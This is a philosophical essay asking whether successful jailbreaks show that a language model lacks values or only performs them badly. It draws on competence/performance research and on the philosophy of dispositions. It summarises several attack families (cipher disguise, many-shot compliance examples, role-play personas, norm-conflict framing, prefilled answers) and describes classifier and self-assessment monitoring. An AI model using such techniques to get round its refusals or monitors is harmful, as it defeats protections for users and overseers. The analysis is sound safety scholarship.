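# Do successful jailbreaks show that a model lacks values, or only that it performs them badly?

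## What a jailbreak is and the two ways to read one

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce something that its training or its developer's rules forbid. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for hate speech or help with weapons, but users keep finding wordings that get the forbidden answer anyway. Security teams treat these wordings as flaws to fix, but they also raise a question about the model itself. A model that regularly refuses harmful requests seems to have something like a concern to avoid harm. If one odd prompt undoes the refusal, that could mean the concern was never there. Whether it does depends on what kind of failure a jailbreak is, which in turn depends on how models come to refuse requests.

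### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. As the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) explains in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and training gradually adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. The result is a "base" model, which is fluent but rather erratic. When users asked the original GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a factual question, it often repeated the question or produced variations on it, as Millière (2025) notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Base models also show no particular tendency to refuse requests. Given the title of a manual for making something dangerous, a base model is likely to continue with the manual, because that kind of text follows such a title.

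Base models can also pick up a task from the prompt. If the prompt contains a few English sentences, each with its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the model supplies the French. Its parameters don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is a large part of why these systems are useful, and some attackers depend on it.

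Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, which makes it helpful but also means it will follow bad instructions. They then train it on preferences. In the best-known version, developers collect prompts that are likely to draw out bad behaviour and sample several answers to each, and human raters compare the answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how much people will like an answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and they can repeat the cycle with fresh ratings. Raters usually judge answers by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless.

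Models learn to refuse at this stage because raters preferred a polite "no" to a compliant answer on harmful requests, and training made the "no" more likely on similar requests. No one writes a rule against causing harm into the model. The training procedure doesn't settle whether the model has learned something as general as such a rule or only a large stock of habits that resemble it.

Developers do not always want a model to refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a change in training method introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its opening example is a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question may come from someone planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. The older method taught the model to refuse, while the newer one aims to make its answer as useful as possible within safety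 limits. A jailbreak therefore requires the model to produce something the rules forbid, and the absence of a refusal is not enough.

### Four families of attack

Millière's 2025 paper sorts attacks into four families. (He calls them "prompt injection attacks", a name that security researchers more often keep for instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads.)

Some attacks disguise the request by misspelling it, putting it into a cipher, or translating it into a language that is rare in the training data. This works on a model that can decode the request and carry it out but can't recognise it as forbidden unless it is in plain English. Other attacks supply examples of compliance, either through a prompt full of exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions or through a long conversation that moves toward the forbidden answer in small steps. The model then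 continues the pattern through in-context learning. In a third kind of attack, the attacker assigns the model a role, such as a character without scruples or a fictional testing mode in which the usual limits do not apply, and the model's training to stay in character works against its training to refuse.

The remaining family exploits conflicts between norms. The attacker describes a situation in which being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and stresses the bad consequences of not helping, or frames the request so that harm seems irrelevant. Millière considers this family the most effective and the hardest to fix, because it uses what post-training instilled to defeat the purpose of post-training.

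The families overlap, and many successful attacks combine several. A cipher may keep the model from detecting that the request is harmful, while a role-play usually leaves the harmful request easy to recognize. Compliance is a rather different event in each case, which matters when drawing conclusions about the model.

### The model and the filters around it

Commercial chatbots often combine a model with safeguard classifiers, separate systems that screen what goes into the model or what comes out. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes the usual arrangement, in which developers train the model to refuse harmful prompts and may also filter its inputs and outputs after release. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one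 layered defence.

An attack can therefore target the model's own refusals or the classifier. Only an attack on the refusals bears directly on the model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. If the classifier stops a request, nobody learns what the model would have answered. If a forbidden answer reaches a user, the model did comply, but the disguise may have served only to get past the classifier. The model might have answered the plain request just as readily, in which case the attack did not overcome any refusal in the model.

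Published test results do not always separate a model's own refusals from the effect of external filters. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm tests closed models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. It chose this approach because a motivated attacker would encounter each model this way. This is sensible for estimating risk, but a closed model's score may partly reflect a filter, while an open-weight model's score depends only on the model's own responses.

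A similar caution applies to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, which estimates what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The two stronger models were protected by a set of safeguards, and an outsider cannot tell from the result alone how much the model itself contributed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies attributes recent gains in robustness to companies' targeted investment in classifiers that "sit around the model" or in extra training, not to the models' greater capability. If he is right, a newer model may be harder to break simply because its developer spent more on protecting it, and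 not because the model cares more about harm.

By late 2026, the leading developers rely on both layers, the model's own refusals and the filters around it, and at least one developer treats the filters as a condition of release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the pause as one of several voluntary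 measures, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Anthropic held back releases because of its classifiers, so it was evidently unwilling to rely on the models' own refusals alone.

One recent technique blurs the line between the layers by making the model that answers also the monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment records whether the request was potentially harmful and, separately, whether Claude refused it. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with false alarms on 1%. Claude could therefore answer a request and then report it as harmful, which would count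 against the view that compliance proves nothing in the model registered a problem.

### Two readings of the same lapse

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot for its readers and has post-trained it never to give away an ending. No separate filter screens its messages. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines and suggests reading on. The reader then asks for a book-club quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key. The chatbot writes the quiz, and the answer key names the murderer.

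On the missing-value reading, the chatbot never had anything like a concern for the reader's surprise. Post-training taught it to decline questions that look like the ones in its training data, and a request for a quiz does not look like them. The chatbot refused earlier because of how the question was worded, so the quiz exposed a lack of concern rather than overriding a real one.

On the blocked-value reading of the same two exchanges, the chatbot does have a value, meaning a stable disposition to treat something, here spoiling the book, as a reason that guides what it does. Something about the quiz kept that disposition from showing. Perhaps the format kept the chatbot from registering that an answer key gives the ending away, or perhaps the pull toward writing a complete quiz was too strong. Similarly, a bookseller who would never tell a customer how a novel ends might well put the murderer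 in an answer key while rushing to finish a quiz before the shop opens, and few would conclude that the bookseller does not care about spoilers.

Both readings predict a refusal followed by a lapse, so neither the chatbot's usual refusals nor the lapse is enough to show whether it cares. To tell the readings apart, one would need to know whether the chatbot would still write out the key if the reader mentioned being only halfway through the book, whether it identifies the key as a spoiler when asked, and whether almost any change of wording works or only this one. Intermediate readings are also possible, since a value might be real but weak, or firm in some kinds of conversation and absent in others.

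Millière comes closest to the missing-value reading. He argues that preference training reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions", and that when a prompt triggers two of them at once, an ordinary model follows whichever one the wording activates more strongly. But he does not conclude that models have no values, and he deliberately frames the problem in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a stance on what it would mean for an AI system to have moral values. Some of his material also supports the other reading. People resolve conflicts between norms badly when they are short of time, overloaded or upset, and con artists exploit this, for example by ringing an employee with plausible credentials and an urgent deadline. Millière replies that people are still far harder to trick than models, because they can usually step back and weigh one duty against the other.

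### What hangs on the answer

The choice between the two readings matters for predicting what the model will do next. It may seem unimportant to someone who only wants to keep dangerous information from getting out, because the attacker has the answer either way, and even an attack that rarely works will almost certainly work eventually if the attacker can keep trying.

Developers can test a model in only some of the situations where it will be used. If the publisher starts selling films, for example, the chatbot may have had no training on film endings. On the blocked-value reading, it should guard those endings too, except perhaps in quizzes. On the missing-value reading, it will guard them only where questions about films resemble the old questions about books. Millière expects current methods to generalize this narrowly, so that training a model to refuse a request about one weapon typically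 carries over to a similar request about another but not to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The two readings also call for different remedies. When an attack becomes public, developers commonly train the model to resist it, and Millière reports that two once-famous attacks no longer work on ChatGPT. He compares the practice to whack-a-mole. If the model lacks the value, each patch adds one more habit, and fixing the underlying problem would take a different kind of training. If the model has the value but something blocks it, developers can work on the obstacle, for instance by making the model better at recognizing disguised requests, and one such improvement might fix many failures. Filters help on either reading, and a developer can install one without having a view about what the model values.

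A test score also means something different under each reading. Suppose testers try 100 times to get the ending out of the chatbot, and it keeps the secret 95 times. If the value is missing, the score mostly reflects how closely the testers' questions resembled the training questions, and more inventive testers could lower it a lot. If the value is blocked, the five failures point to particular conditions that interfere with it, and the score should hold up in new tests as long as those conditions stay rare.

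## Competence, performance and the marks of a mere performance failure

The blocked-value reading relies on the idea that someone can have an ability and still fail to show it. Linguists have used this idea since the 1960s to explain why people who know a language still make mistakes in it. Psychologists later applied it to infants and animals, and some researchers now apply it to language models. Their methods for telling a missing ability from a hidden one can also help interpret jailbreaks.

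### Slips of the tongue and nested sentences

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Ordinary speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan in mid-sentence, so a linguist who treated all of it as grammatical would get the grammar wrong. Chomsky therefore based his theory on an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction or error. Only that speaker's behaviour would directly reflect knowledge of the language. What real people say depends on more than this knowledge, so the linguist has to work backwards from their speech to the rules.

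A slip of the tongue is the simplest case of a performance failure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday". They know the past tense of "swim", and most would correct themselves at once.

Other sentences follow every rule of grammar but are still hard to understand. One of Chomsky's begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The meaning is simple: the students recognised a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Chomsky called such sentences grammatical but unacceptable, meaning that the rules of English allow them although people can't readily understand them. He attributed the difficulty to the limits of memory. A listener has to keep the clause about the man open while dealing with the clause about the boy, and keep that one open while dealing with the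 students. The listener has much less to hold in mind when each new clause comes at the end, as in a sentence about a cat that caught a rat that stole some cheese.

This explanation is convincing because it identifies an obstacle and predicts which sentences the obstacle will affect. Given pencil and paper, readers can also work out who recognised whom, so they must know the rules. As Firestone points out, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin is different, because they lack the knowledge and pencil and paper wouldn't help.

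### Infants, gravity and a chimpanzee called Nim

Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern that the toys will fall. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To tell which, psychologists put on puppet shows for infants in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. Looking time is an indirect measure of what an infant expects, but it requires no skill with the hands.

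His other case turned out differently. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't start speaking English, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the rules for building complex phrases. His failure was more informative than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because the vocal tract couldn't explain it.

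In both investigations, a creature did not do what adult humans do, so the researchers identified an obstacle and found a test without it. The infants then did well and Nim did not. The infants' result is somewhat more conclusive. Once infants have shown that they expect objects to fall, their clumsiness with toys is only weak evidence that they lack this expectation. Nim, however, could conceivably have had an ability that a more accommodating test would have brought out. Firestone accepts this and claims only that there is now much less room for superficial explanations. He wants researchers to treat the failures of machines in the same way, and adds three rules for keeping comparisons with people fair.

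### A definition that suits machines

Firestone describes competence as what a system knows, which invites the objection that a language model doesn't know anything, at least not as a person does. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "know". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets the standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A pocket calculator can have competence in this sense, so we can ask whether a model's failures are misleading about its competence without first deciding whether it has a mind.

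Performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the material, and a well-prepared student who panics can fail it. Safety tests can mislead in both ways too. For example, a weak model that can't decode a cipher will never answer a harmful request written in it, so it will get a perfect score on a test made up of such requests. That score is no evidence of how the model treats harmful requests it can read.

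Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always apply the distinction in one direction, warning that a good result may be shallow but taking a bad result at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of what this can miss. In a false-belief test, which requires keeping track of someone else's untrue belief, a base model may be unable to answer in the required format and still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

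### What can hide a competence in a language model

An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure that is not part of the competence in question. Millière and Rathkopf begin with familiar examples. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but ignore a mark on its body because it has no motivation to remove it. A bilingual child may stumble in a vocabulary test because a word from the other language interferes. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf find comparable factors in language models.

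Some performance failures come from the test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined 13 openly available base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested whether the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using pairs that differed in a single detail, such as "that chair" and "that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more correct and had it answer 1 or 2. In the other, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The models generally did better without the question, and some did little better than chance with it. To answer the question, a model has to interpret it and match a sentence to a number, and neither step has anything to do with grammar.

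Removing such a demand makes a test purer, which is different from making it easier. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make a sum harder, but turning the sum into a story about shopping adds a separate task. They also predicted that extra demands would hurt weaker models most, as they hurt younger children most. The gap between the two versions was smaller in larger models overall, although the effect for grammar only just reached statistical significance and two model families hardly showed it. They also admit that their notion of a task demand is informal.

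Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that if models have a competence at all, it is natural to look for it in the probabilities they assign to sentences and to treat their answers to prompts as performance. This works well for grammar, since a base model learns its grammar by predicting text. It is less helpful for refusals, because the probability a model assigns to refusing a request is already part of the behaviour whose meaning is in dispute.

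A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Many problems need more steps than it can complete when it has to reply directly. Telling it to write out its reasoning often improves the result, and newer reasoning models write long chains of working by default. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal computation as often as the experimenter likes without writing anything down. In one test item, a person making lamps from glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model's leading answer for what was too big is "jars". After more repetitions, with nothing else changed, it settles on the correct answer, "glow sticks".

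A third source of performance failure is interference inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that four hours after ten is two. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method that also worked for new sums. The memorised answers interfered with this method and lowered the network's scores on new sums until further training removed them. One learned mechanism can therefore hide another, so that a network can do more than its scores suggest. But this network did only modular addition, and the finding may not apply to a chatbot deciding whether to answer a request.

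Millière and Rathkopf also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to dismiss a competence because the model achieves it in a way humans don't. A network that adds numbers by a method no person uses is still competent at addition if the method works for new numbers. A giant table of memorised sums would not make it competent, because the table would be useless for any sum not in it. Similarly, a model can have a general capacity to withhold harmful help without feeling anything like a pang of conscience, but it needs something better than a table of forbidden phrases. The missing-value reading amounts to the suspicion that the model has only such a table, or something close to one.

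### Finding the part that failed

To call a factor auxiliary, we need a way to tell what belongs to a competence. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking at the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. A failure counts against the competence if it originates in these, and is auxiliary if it originates in other parts.

Whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or only poor performance can differ from one system to another. Webb and colleagues showed that language models could match people at completing analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. A person who can glance back at the scrambled alphabet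 hardly notices the counting.

The criterion needs some care because an ability often depends on factors that nobody would count as part of it. An animal that passes the mirror test relies on its motivation to remove the mark, so motivation contributes to its success. Millière and Rathkopf nonetheless treat a lack of motivation as an auxiliary cause of failure. Applying their criterion consistently requires deciding in advance which factors make up the competence and which only help to display it.

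For a jailbreak, the most obvious competence to consider is the capacity to withhold harmful help, though whether a value behaves like a capacity at all is a separate question. On the simplest account, an ordinary refusal has two stages: something in the model detects that the request is harmful, and this leads the model to decline. An attack could disrupt either stage, and the four families of attack do not all seem to disrupt the same one.

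When an attacker disguises a request, the model usually fails first at recognising the harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that an attack using computer code as a disguise suppressed the model's internal signals of both harm and refusal while it read the prompt. This is a failure of competence if the competence in question is recognising harm in any format. But it is almost no evidence about whether the model holds back once it has recognised harm, because here it never recognised the harm. Similarly, a night watchman who lets in a burglar dressed as a courier is easily fooled by a uniform, but he may still be quite unwilling to let in anyone he knows to be a burglar. Whether a disguised attack reveals a failure of competence is therefore clear once we specify which competence we mean.

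Prompts full of compliant examples look more like a case of interference, because the model picks up the pattern through in-context learning, which seems distinct from whatever produces its refusals. The closest direct evidence is from a related attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer so that it appears to have agreed already. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that this could make refusals collapse while the model's internal representation of harm stayed exactly the same, so the model evidently still recognized the harm. But the step from recognition to refusal also helps explain why the model normally succeeds, and the criterion alone doesn't show whether a strong pattern overpowered a sound connection between recognition and refusal or whether that connection was weak from the start.

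Role-play jailbreaks are harder to classify. Staying in character seems to be a separate skill from refusing harmful requests, which would make the assigned role an outside influence on refusal. However, the polite assistant that normally refuses may itself be a character that post-training taught the model to play. If the same mechanism produces both the assistant and the harmful character, the failure comes from something that also explains the model's success. The criterion then counts the failure against the model's competence, even though the mechanism is working much as it always does.

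Whether a norm conflict reveals a mere performance failure depends almost entirely on how one describes the competence. If it is the capacity to avoid harm, the pull toward being helpful is a competing process that interferes with it, like the bilingual child's other language. If it is the capacity to weigh harm against helpfulness, the competence itself has failed. Millière takes the latter view in his paper on norm conflicts. He considers the objection that models fall for these attacks because they don't notice how absurd the attacker's story is, which would make the failure one of understanding. He replies that a model readily calls such a story unusual when asked about it directly. He adds that some of these attacks tell plausible stories, and that the conflict would remain even if the stories were true.

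The point about plausible stories is the stronger of the two. If a model is fooled by a ruse it can spot when asked, it has the competence to spot it, and something about the attack must have kept it from using that competence. Such a case is about as good an example as the blocked-value reading could have. When the story is plausible, there is no ruse to spot, so the failure must come from how the model handled the conflict.

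### When every failure has an excuse

Suppose the publisher's chatbot names the murderer in a quiz, then in a plot summary and then in a birthday poem. A defender could blame the quiz format, the pressure to make the summary complete and the difficulty of finding a rhyme. Each excuse might be reasonable on its own. But if the defender can always find another, the claim that the chatbot cares about spoilers would fit any behavior. The chatbot would withhold the murderer's name only when a reader asks for it directly, as we would expect on the missing-value reading.

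People's errors are often excused in this way by default. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the habit of comparing machines with an idealised human, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". A tester may expect near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring the mistakes that people make. One remedy is to discount some of the model's errors as well, when there is reason to think competing processes caused them. Another is to count human errors too, provided that people and models are tested under matched conditions. Either remedy removes the double standard, but the tester must still work out whether a particular excuse is justified.

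An excuse is testable when it rests on a factor that someone can remove. If that factor was responsible, behaviour should recover once it is gone. The puppet shows removed the infants' need to use their clumsy hands, and sign language removed Nim's need for a vocal tract capable of speech. The infants' behaviour changed, which supported the excuse made for them, but Nim's did not, which undermined his.

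To apply this test to a jailbreak, a researcher has to remove one suspected cause of the failure and leave the rest of the attack in place. Removing the whole disguise or story doesn't help decide between the two readings, because an attack only counts as a jailbreak if the model would refuse the plain request, so both readings predict a refusal. For a request in cipher, the researcher could have the model decode the message before responding to it. If the model still complies, the effort of decoding was probably not the problem.

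The change must also not supply the missing competence. In the quiz example, the reader could add a note saying that the answer key names the murderer. This gives the chatbot a fact and leaves it to decide what to do. If the chatbot then withholds the name, it probably hadn't noticed the spoiler before. An order not to reveal the murderer would be a poor test, since a chatbot with no concern for spoilers might obey it too. The puppet shows met this condition because they gave the infants a new way to respond without first teaching them that objects fall.

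A real obstacle should also have other effects. Chomsky could predict which sentences would overload a listener's memory, and Hu and Frank could predict which models would struggle most with an added question. If the quiz format really distracts the chatbot, the chatbot should also become careless about other things, such as a standing instruction to keep its messages short. If the distraction appears only in the failure it was invented to explain, that excuse deserves much less trust.

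Researchers can sometimes remove the factor inside the model without changing the prompt. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that under a role-play attack, a model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests persisted at the request itself but weakened where the answer began. They also found that reversing selected internal changes restored refusals. Such an edit could also produce refusals by making a model refuse everything, so the researchers tested matched harmless requests too.

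Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to check for auxiliary factors is to look inside the model, but they add that researchers can find information in a network that has little effect on what it does. An experimenter who finds a signal of harm in a model that complies therefore also has to change that signal and see whether the behaviour changes. Firestone expects the best results from combining internal measurements with behavioural tests, since limits on what a system takes in can distort both.

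If the behaviour recovers when the proposed factor is removed, the failure was at least partly one of performance. If it doesn't, the defender can propose another factor, but each fair attempt that fails makes the excuse less believable. Even a clear recovery doesn't show that the model has a deep concern, because a shallow habit can be blocked just as easily. Suppose a chatbot has learned only to decline the question "Who is the murderer?" and doesn't recognise the question when a reader misspells it. Correcting the misspelling, a genuine auxiliary factor, restores the refusal, but the chatbot would still give away the ending to anyone who asked who inherits the house.

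## What it would take for a model to have a value

Linguists distinguished competence from performance to describe capacities, and a value is not obviously a capacity. A bookkeeper who makes mistakes whenever the boss is watching can still do sums. But if a man is gentle with everyone until somebody suggests being cruel, and then always goes along with it, it would be odd to say that he values kindness and merely performs it badly under persuasion. He was able to be kind each time, but he seems to lack enough commitment to kindness to turn the suggestion down.

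Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give the example of a person who is capable of smoking but not disposed to smoke, although it is hard to imagine someone disposed to do something they can't do. Evidence that a model can withhold harmful help therefore doesn't show that it values avoiding harm. Persuasion also seems to test a value more directly than a skill, since it is just another distraction for someone exercising a skill.

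Still, someone can have a value and fail to act on it. A kind person may make a hurtful joke about funerals because they don't know that a listener's relative has died. Whether a jailbroken model is more like this person or like the man who goes along with cruelty depends on what sort of disposition a value is and how it can fail to show in behavior.

### Desires, values and the simple analysis

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's well-known dispositional account of desire and belief. Someone desires an outcome if they are inclined to do whatever would produce it if their beliefs were true. Someone believes a claim if they are inclined to do whatever would get them what they desire if that claim and their other beliefs were true. Because each state is defined in terms of the other, a single action rarely reveals a desire. A host who serves poisonous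 mushrooms, thinking they are chanterelles, may want very much to keep the guests safe. Likewise, a model that answers a disguised harmful request without recognizing the harm may still want to avoid causing it.

Valuing something involves more than desiring it. A smoker can crave a cigarette without thinking that the craving is any reason to smoke, but someone who values something treats it as a reason. A value should therefore affect more than the final act. Some philosophers think that even a desire directs attention, and someone who values kindness will usually notice when a joke is about to hurt someone.

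If values are dispositions, we also need to know what it is to have a disposition. The simplest answer is the simple conditional analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006):

*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C obtained.*

On one analysis of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Likewise, a model is disposed to refuse requests for harmful help if and only if it would refuse such a request in any wording. A jailbroken model receives such a request and does not refuse, so on this analysis it lacks the disposition. The quick inference from "it complied" to "it does not care" depends on something like this analysis, which many philosophers now reject.

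### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. In his example, a wire counts as live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A live wire is connected to a device, which Martin called an electro-fink, that makes the wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as no conductor touches it, but it would not conduct if one did. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker works in much the same way. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

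A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile, but a blow won't break it. Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference between a mask and a fink with a fire in a fireplace that could burn the house down if it grew too hot. A sprinkler that puts out the fire is a fink, because it removes the danger. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns just as fiercely but can't spread.

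A jailbreak works as a fink if the message that asks for harmful help also temporarily removes whatever would have made the model refuse. A message that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character might do this. The model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, so the loss can only be in its temporary internal state. Someone who thinks the disposition is in the parameters would say the model still has it, and would call the same attack a mask.

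A jailbreak masks a model's tendency to refuse if the tendency remains but something keeps it from affecting the answer. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it may be an example, since this attack left the model's internal representation of harm unchanged. However, a model could still represent harm without having any tendency to refuse.

The analysis also fails in the other direction. Lewis imagined a man who hates the sound of styrofoam so much that he tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck, yet it isn't fragile. The man is a mimic, something that produces the usual sign of a disposition in an object that lacks it. A safeguard classifier can be a mimic too, because it makes a chatbot appear to decline requests that the model would have answered.

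Lewis repaired the analysis by requiring a cause inside the object. Slightly simplified, his version is that x is disposed to M in C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C obtained and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M. The wire on the circuit breaker meets this definition because it has free electrons that would carry a current if it kept them. To apply the definition to a model, researchers would have to find out which mechanism in the model produces refusals, and whether that mechanism would still produce a refusal if it stayed in place during an attack.

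This solves the problem of finks but not of masks, since the packed glass keeps its brittle structure and still doesn't break. Lewis responded by describing the disposition more exactly, as one to break when struck without packing. Other philosophers defend the simple analysis in the same way. But this remedy is too easy to apply. Any model that ever refuses is disposed to refuse "unless someone jailbreaks it", and a developer could say this even of a model that almost any rewording would jailbreak.

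Sungho Choi tries to avoid such emptiness by appealing to ordinary conditions, meaning conditions that users of the concept regard as ordinary. He accepts that if packing were common enough to count as ordinary, the packed glass would not be fragile. Applied to chatbots, this has the awkward result that a model could lose its disposition to refuse just because jailbreaks had become popular, without any change in the model itself. Lewis would reject this, because he holds that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.

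### When the obstacle is part of the model

Packing and circuit breakers are separate from the things they protect. A jailbreak prompt also comes from outside the model, but it works through the model's own tendencies to follow instructions, continue patterns and stay in character. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition that one of its own internal features blocks.

Handfield and Bird think a lasting feature of a thing can't mask that thing's own dispositions. Joon, for example, is lactose intolerant but can drink milk comfortably if he mixes in lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. The added enzyme masks his intolerance without removing it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant too but his enzyme always masks it. By the same reasoning, a model isn't reluctant to cause harm if its eagerness to help always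 overrides that supposed reluctance.

They are willing to allow an exception, proposed by Michael Fara, for temporary obstacles. Saul knows how to add but gets his sums wrong when drunk. On Fara's view he still has the disposition to add correctly while drunk, but the exception would not cover a permanently poor memory. An attack that builds up an unusual state over a long conversation is somewhat like being drunk, because the state ends with the conversation. An attack that simply appeals to the model's helpfulness is more like a poor memory, because the model is helpful in every conversation.

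Randolph Clarke thinks lasting internal masks are possible. He recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He was disposed both to carry the ball all the way and to drop it, and both dispositions were his own. Choi objects that, on this reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust, since it has the sort of structure that makes metals rust and only its own oxide layer protects it.

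Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, suggests that it makes sense to attribute opposed dispositions to the same thing if they belong to different circumstances or are both fairly weak. A metal rod may be disposed to break when dropped in a laboratory close to absolute zero but not on a kitchen floor. A young player may count as disposed to carry the ball all the way if he manages it in 30% of cases, and as disposed to drop it if he does so in 20%. But if a bird flies in 90% of the cases in which nothing supports it, it can fall in at most 10% of them, so it cannot also have a strong disposition to fall.

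On this view, a model can be strongly disposed both to refuse a plain request and to comply when the same request is part of a story. But it can't be strongly disposed to refuse requests in stories if its tendency to tell stories nearly always overrides its tendency to refuse. To argue that such a model's value is masked, a defender would need to show that the obstacle is more unusual than a story.

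Internal conflict seems ordinary, at least for desires. In *Desires and Dispositions* (2009), Ashwell gives the example of someone who wants coffee for its taste but also wants to skip it in order to sleep. Ashwell argues that this person has conflicting dispositions to behave, and that objects in general can have conflicting dispositions. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell adds that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept internal ones.

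Accepting them also raises what Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and answers 456 instead of 466. If he is disposed to give both answers, we need a reason to say that 466 shows which rule he follows. The same problem arises for a model that refuses some harmful requests and answers others. Observers may disagree about whether it values avoiding harm and its urge to please interferes, or it values pleasing people and its trained refusals interfere. Counting refusals won't settle this, because most users never attempt a jailbreak. It would help to know which tendency explains more of the model's other behaviour, for instance whether it volunteers warnings that users would rather not read.

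### Whether a value has to be robust

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that love, honesty and respect must hold up under different circumstances. A skill doesn't have to, since a pianist who plays well only in a silent room still plays well. But you enjoy a friend's honesty only if the friend tells you the truth and would still have told it if things had been different, even in unlikely ways. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen falls for Jack, who has told her that his name is Ernest. Pettit doubts that this is love, because it depends on the name.

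Unlikely situations matter when someone can choose to bring them about. Pettit contrasts two kinds of protection. We take a vaccine because it makes an illness less likely, but when our safety depends on what another person chooses to do, we want protection even against choices they probably won't make. In a jailbreak, the person choosing is an attacker who looks for the unlikely situation in which the model gives way, so that situation's rarity in ordinary use is little reassurance.

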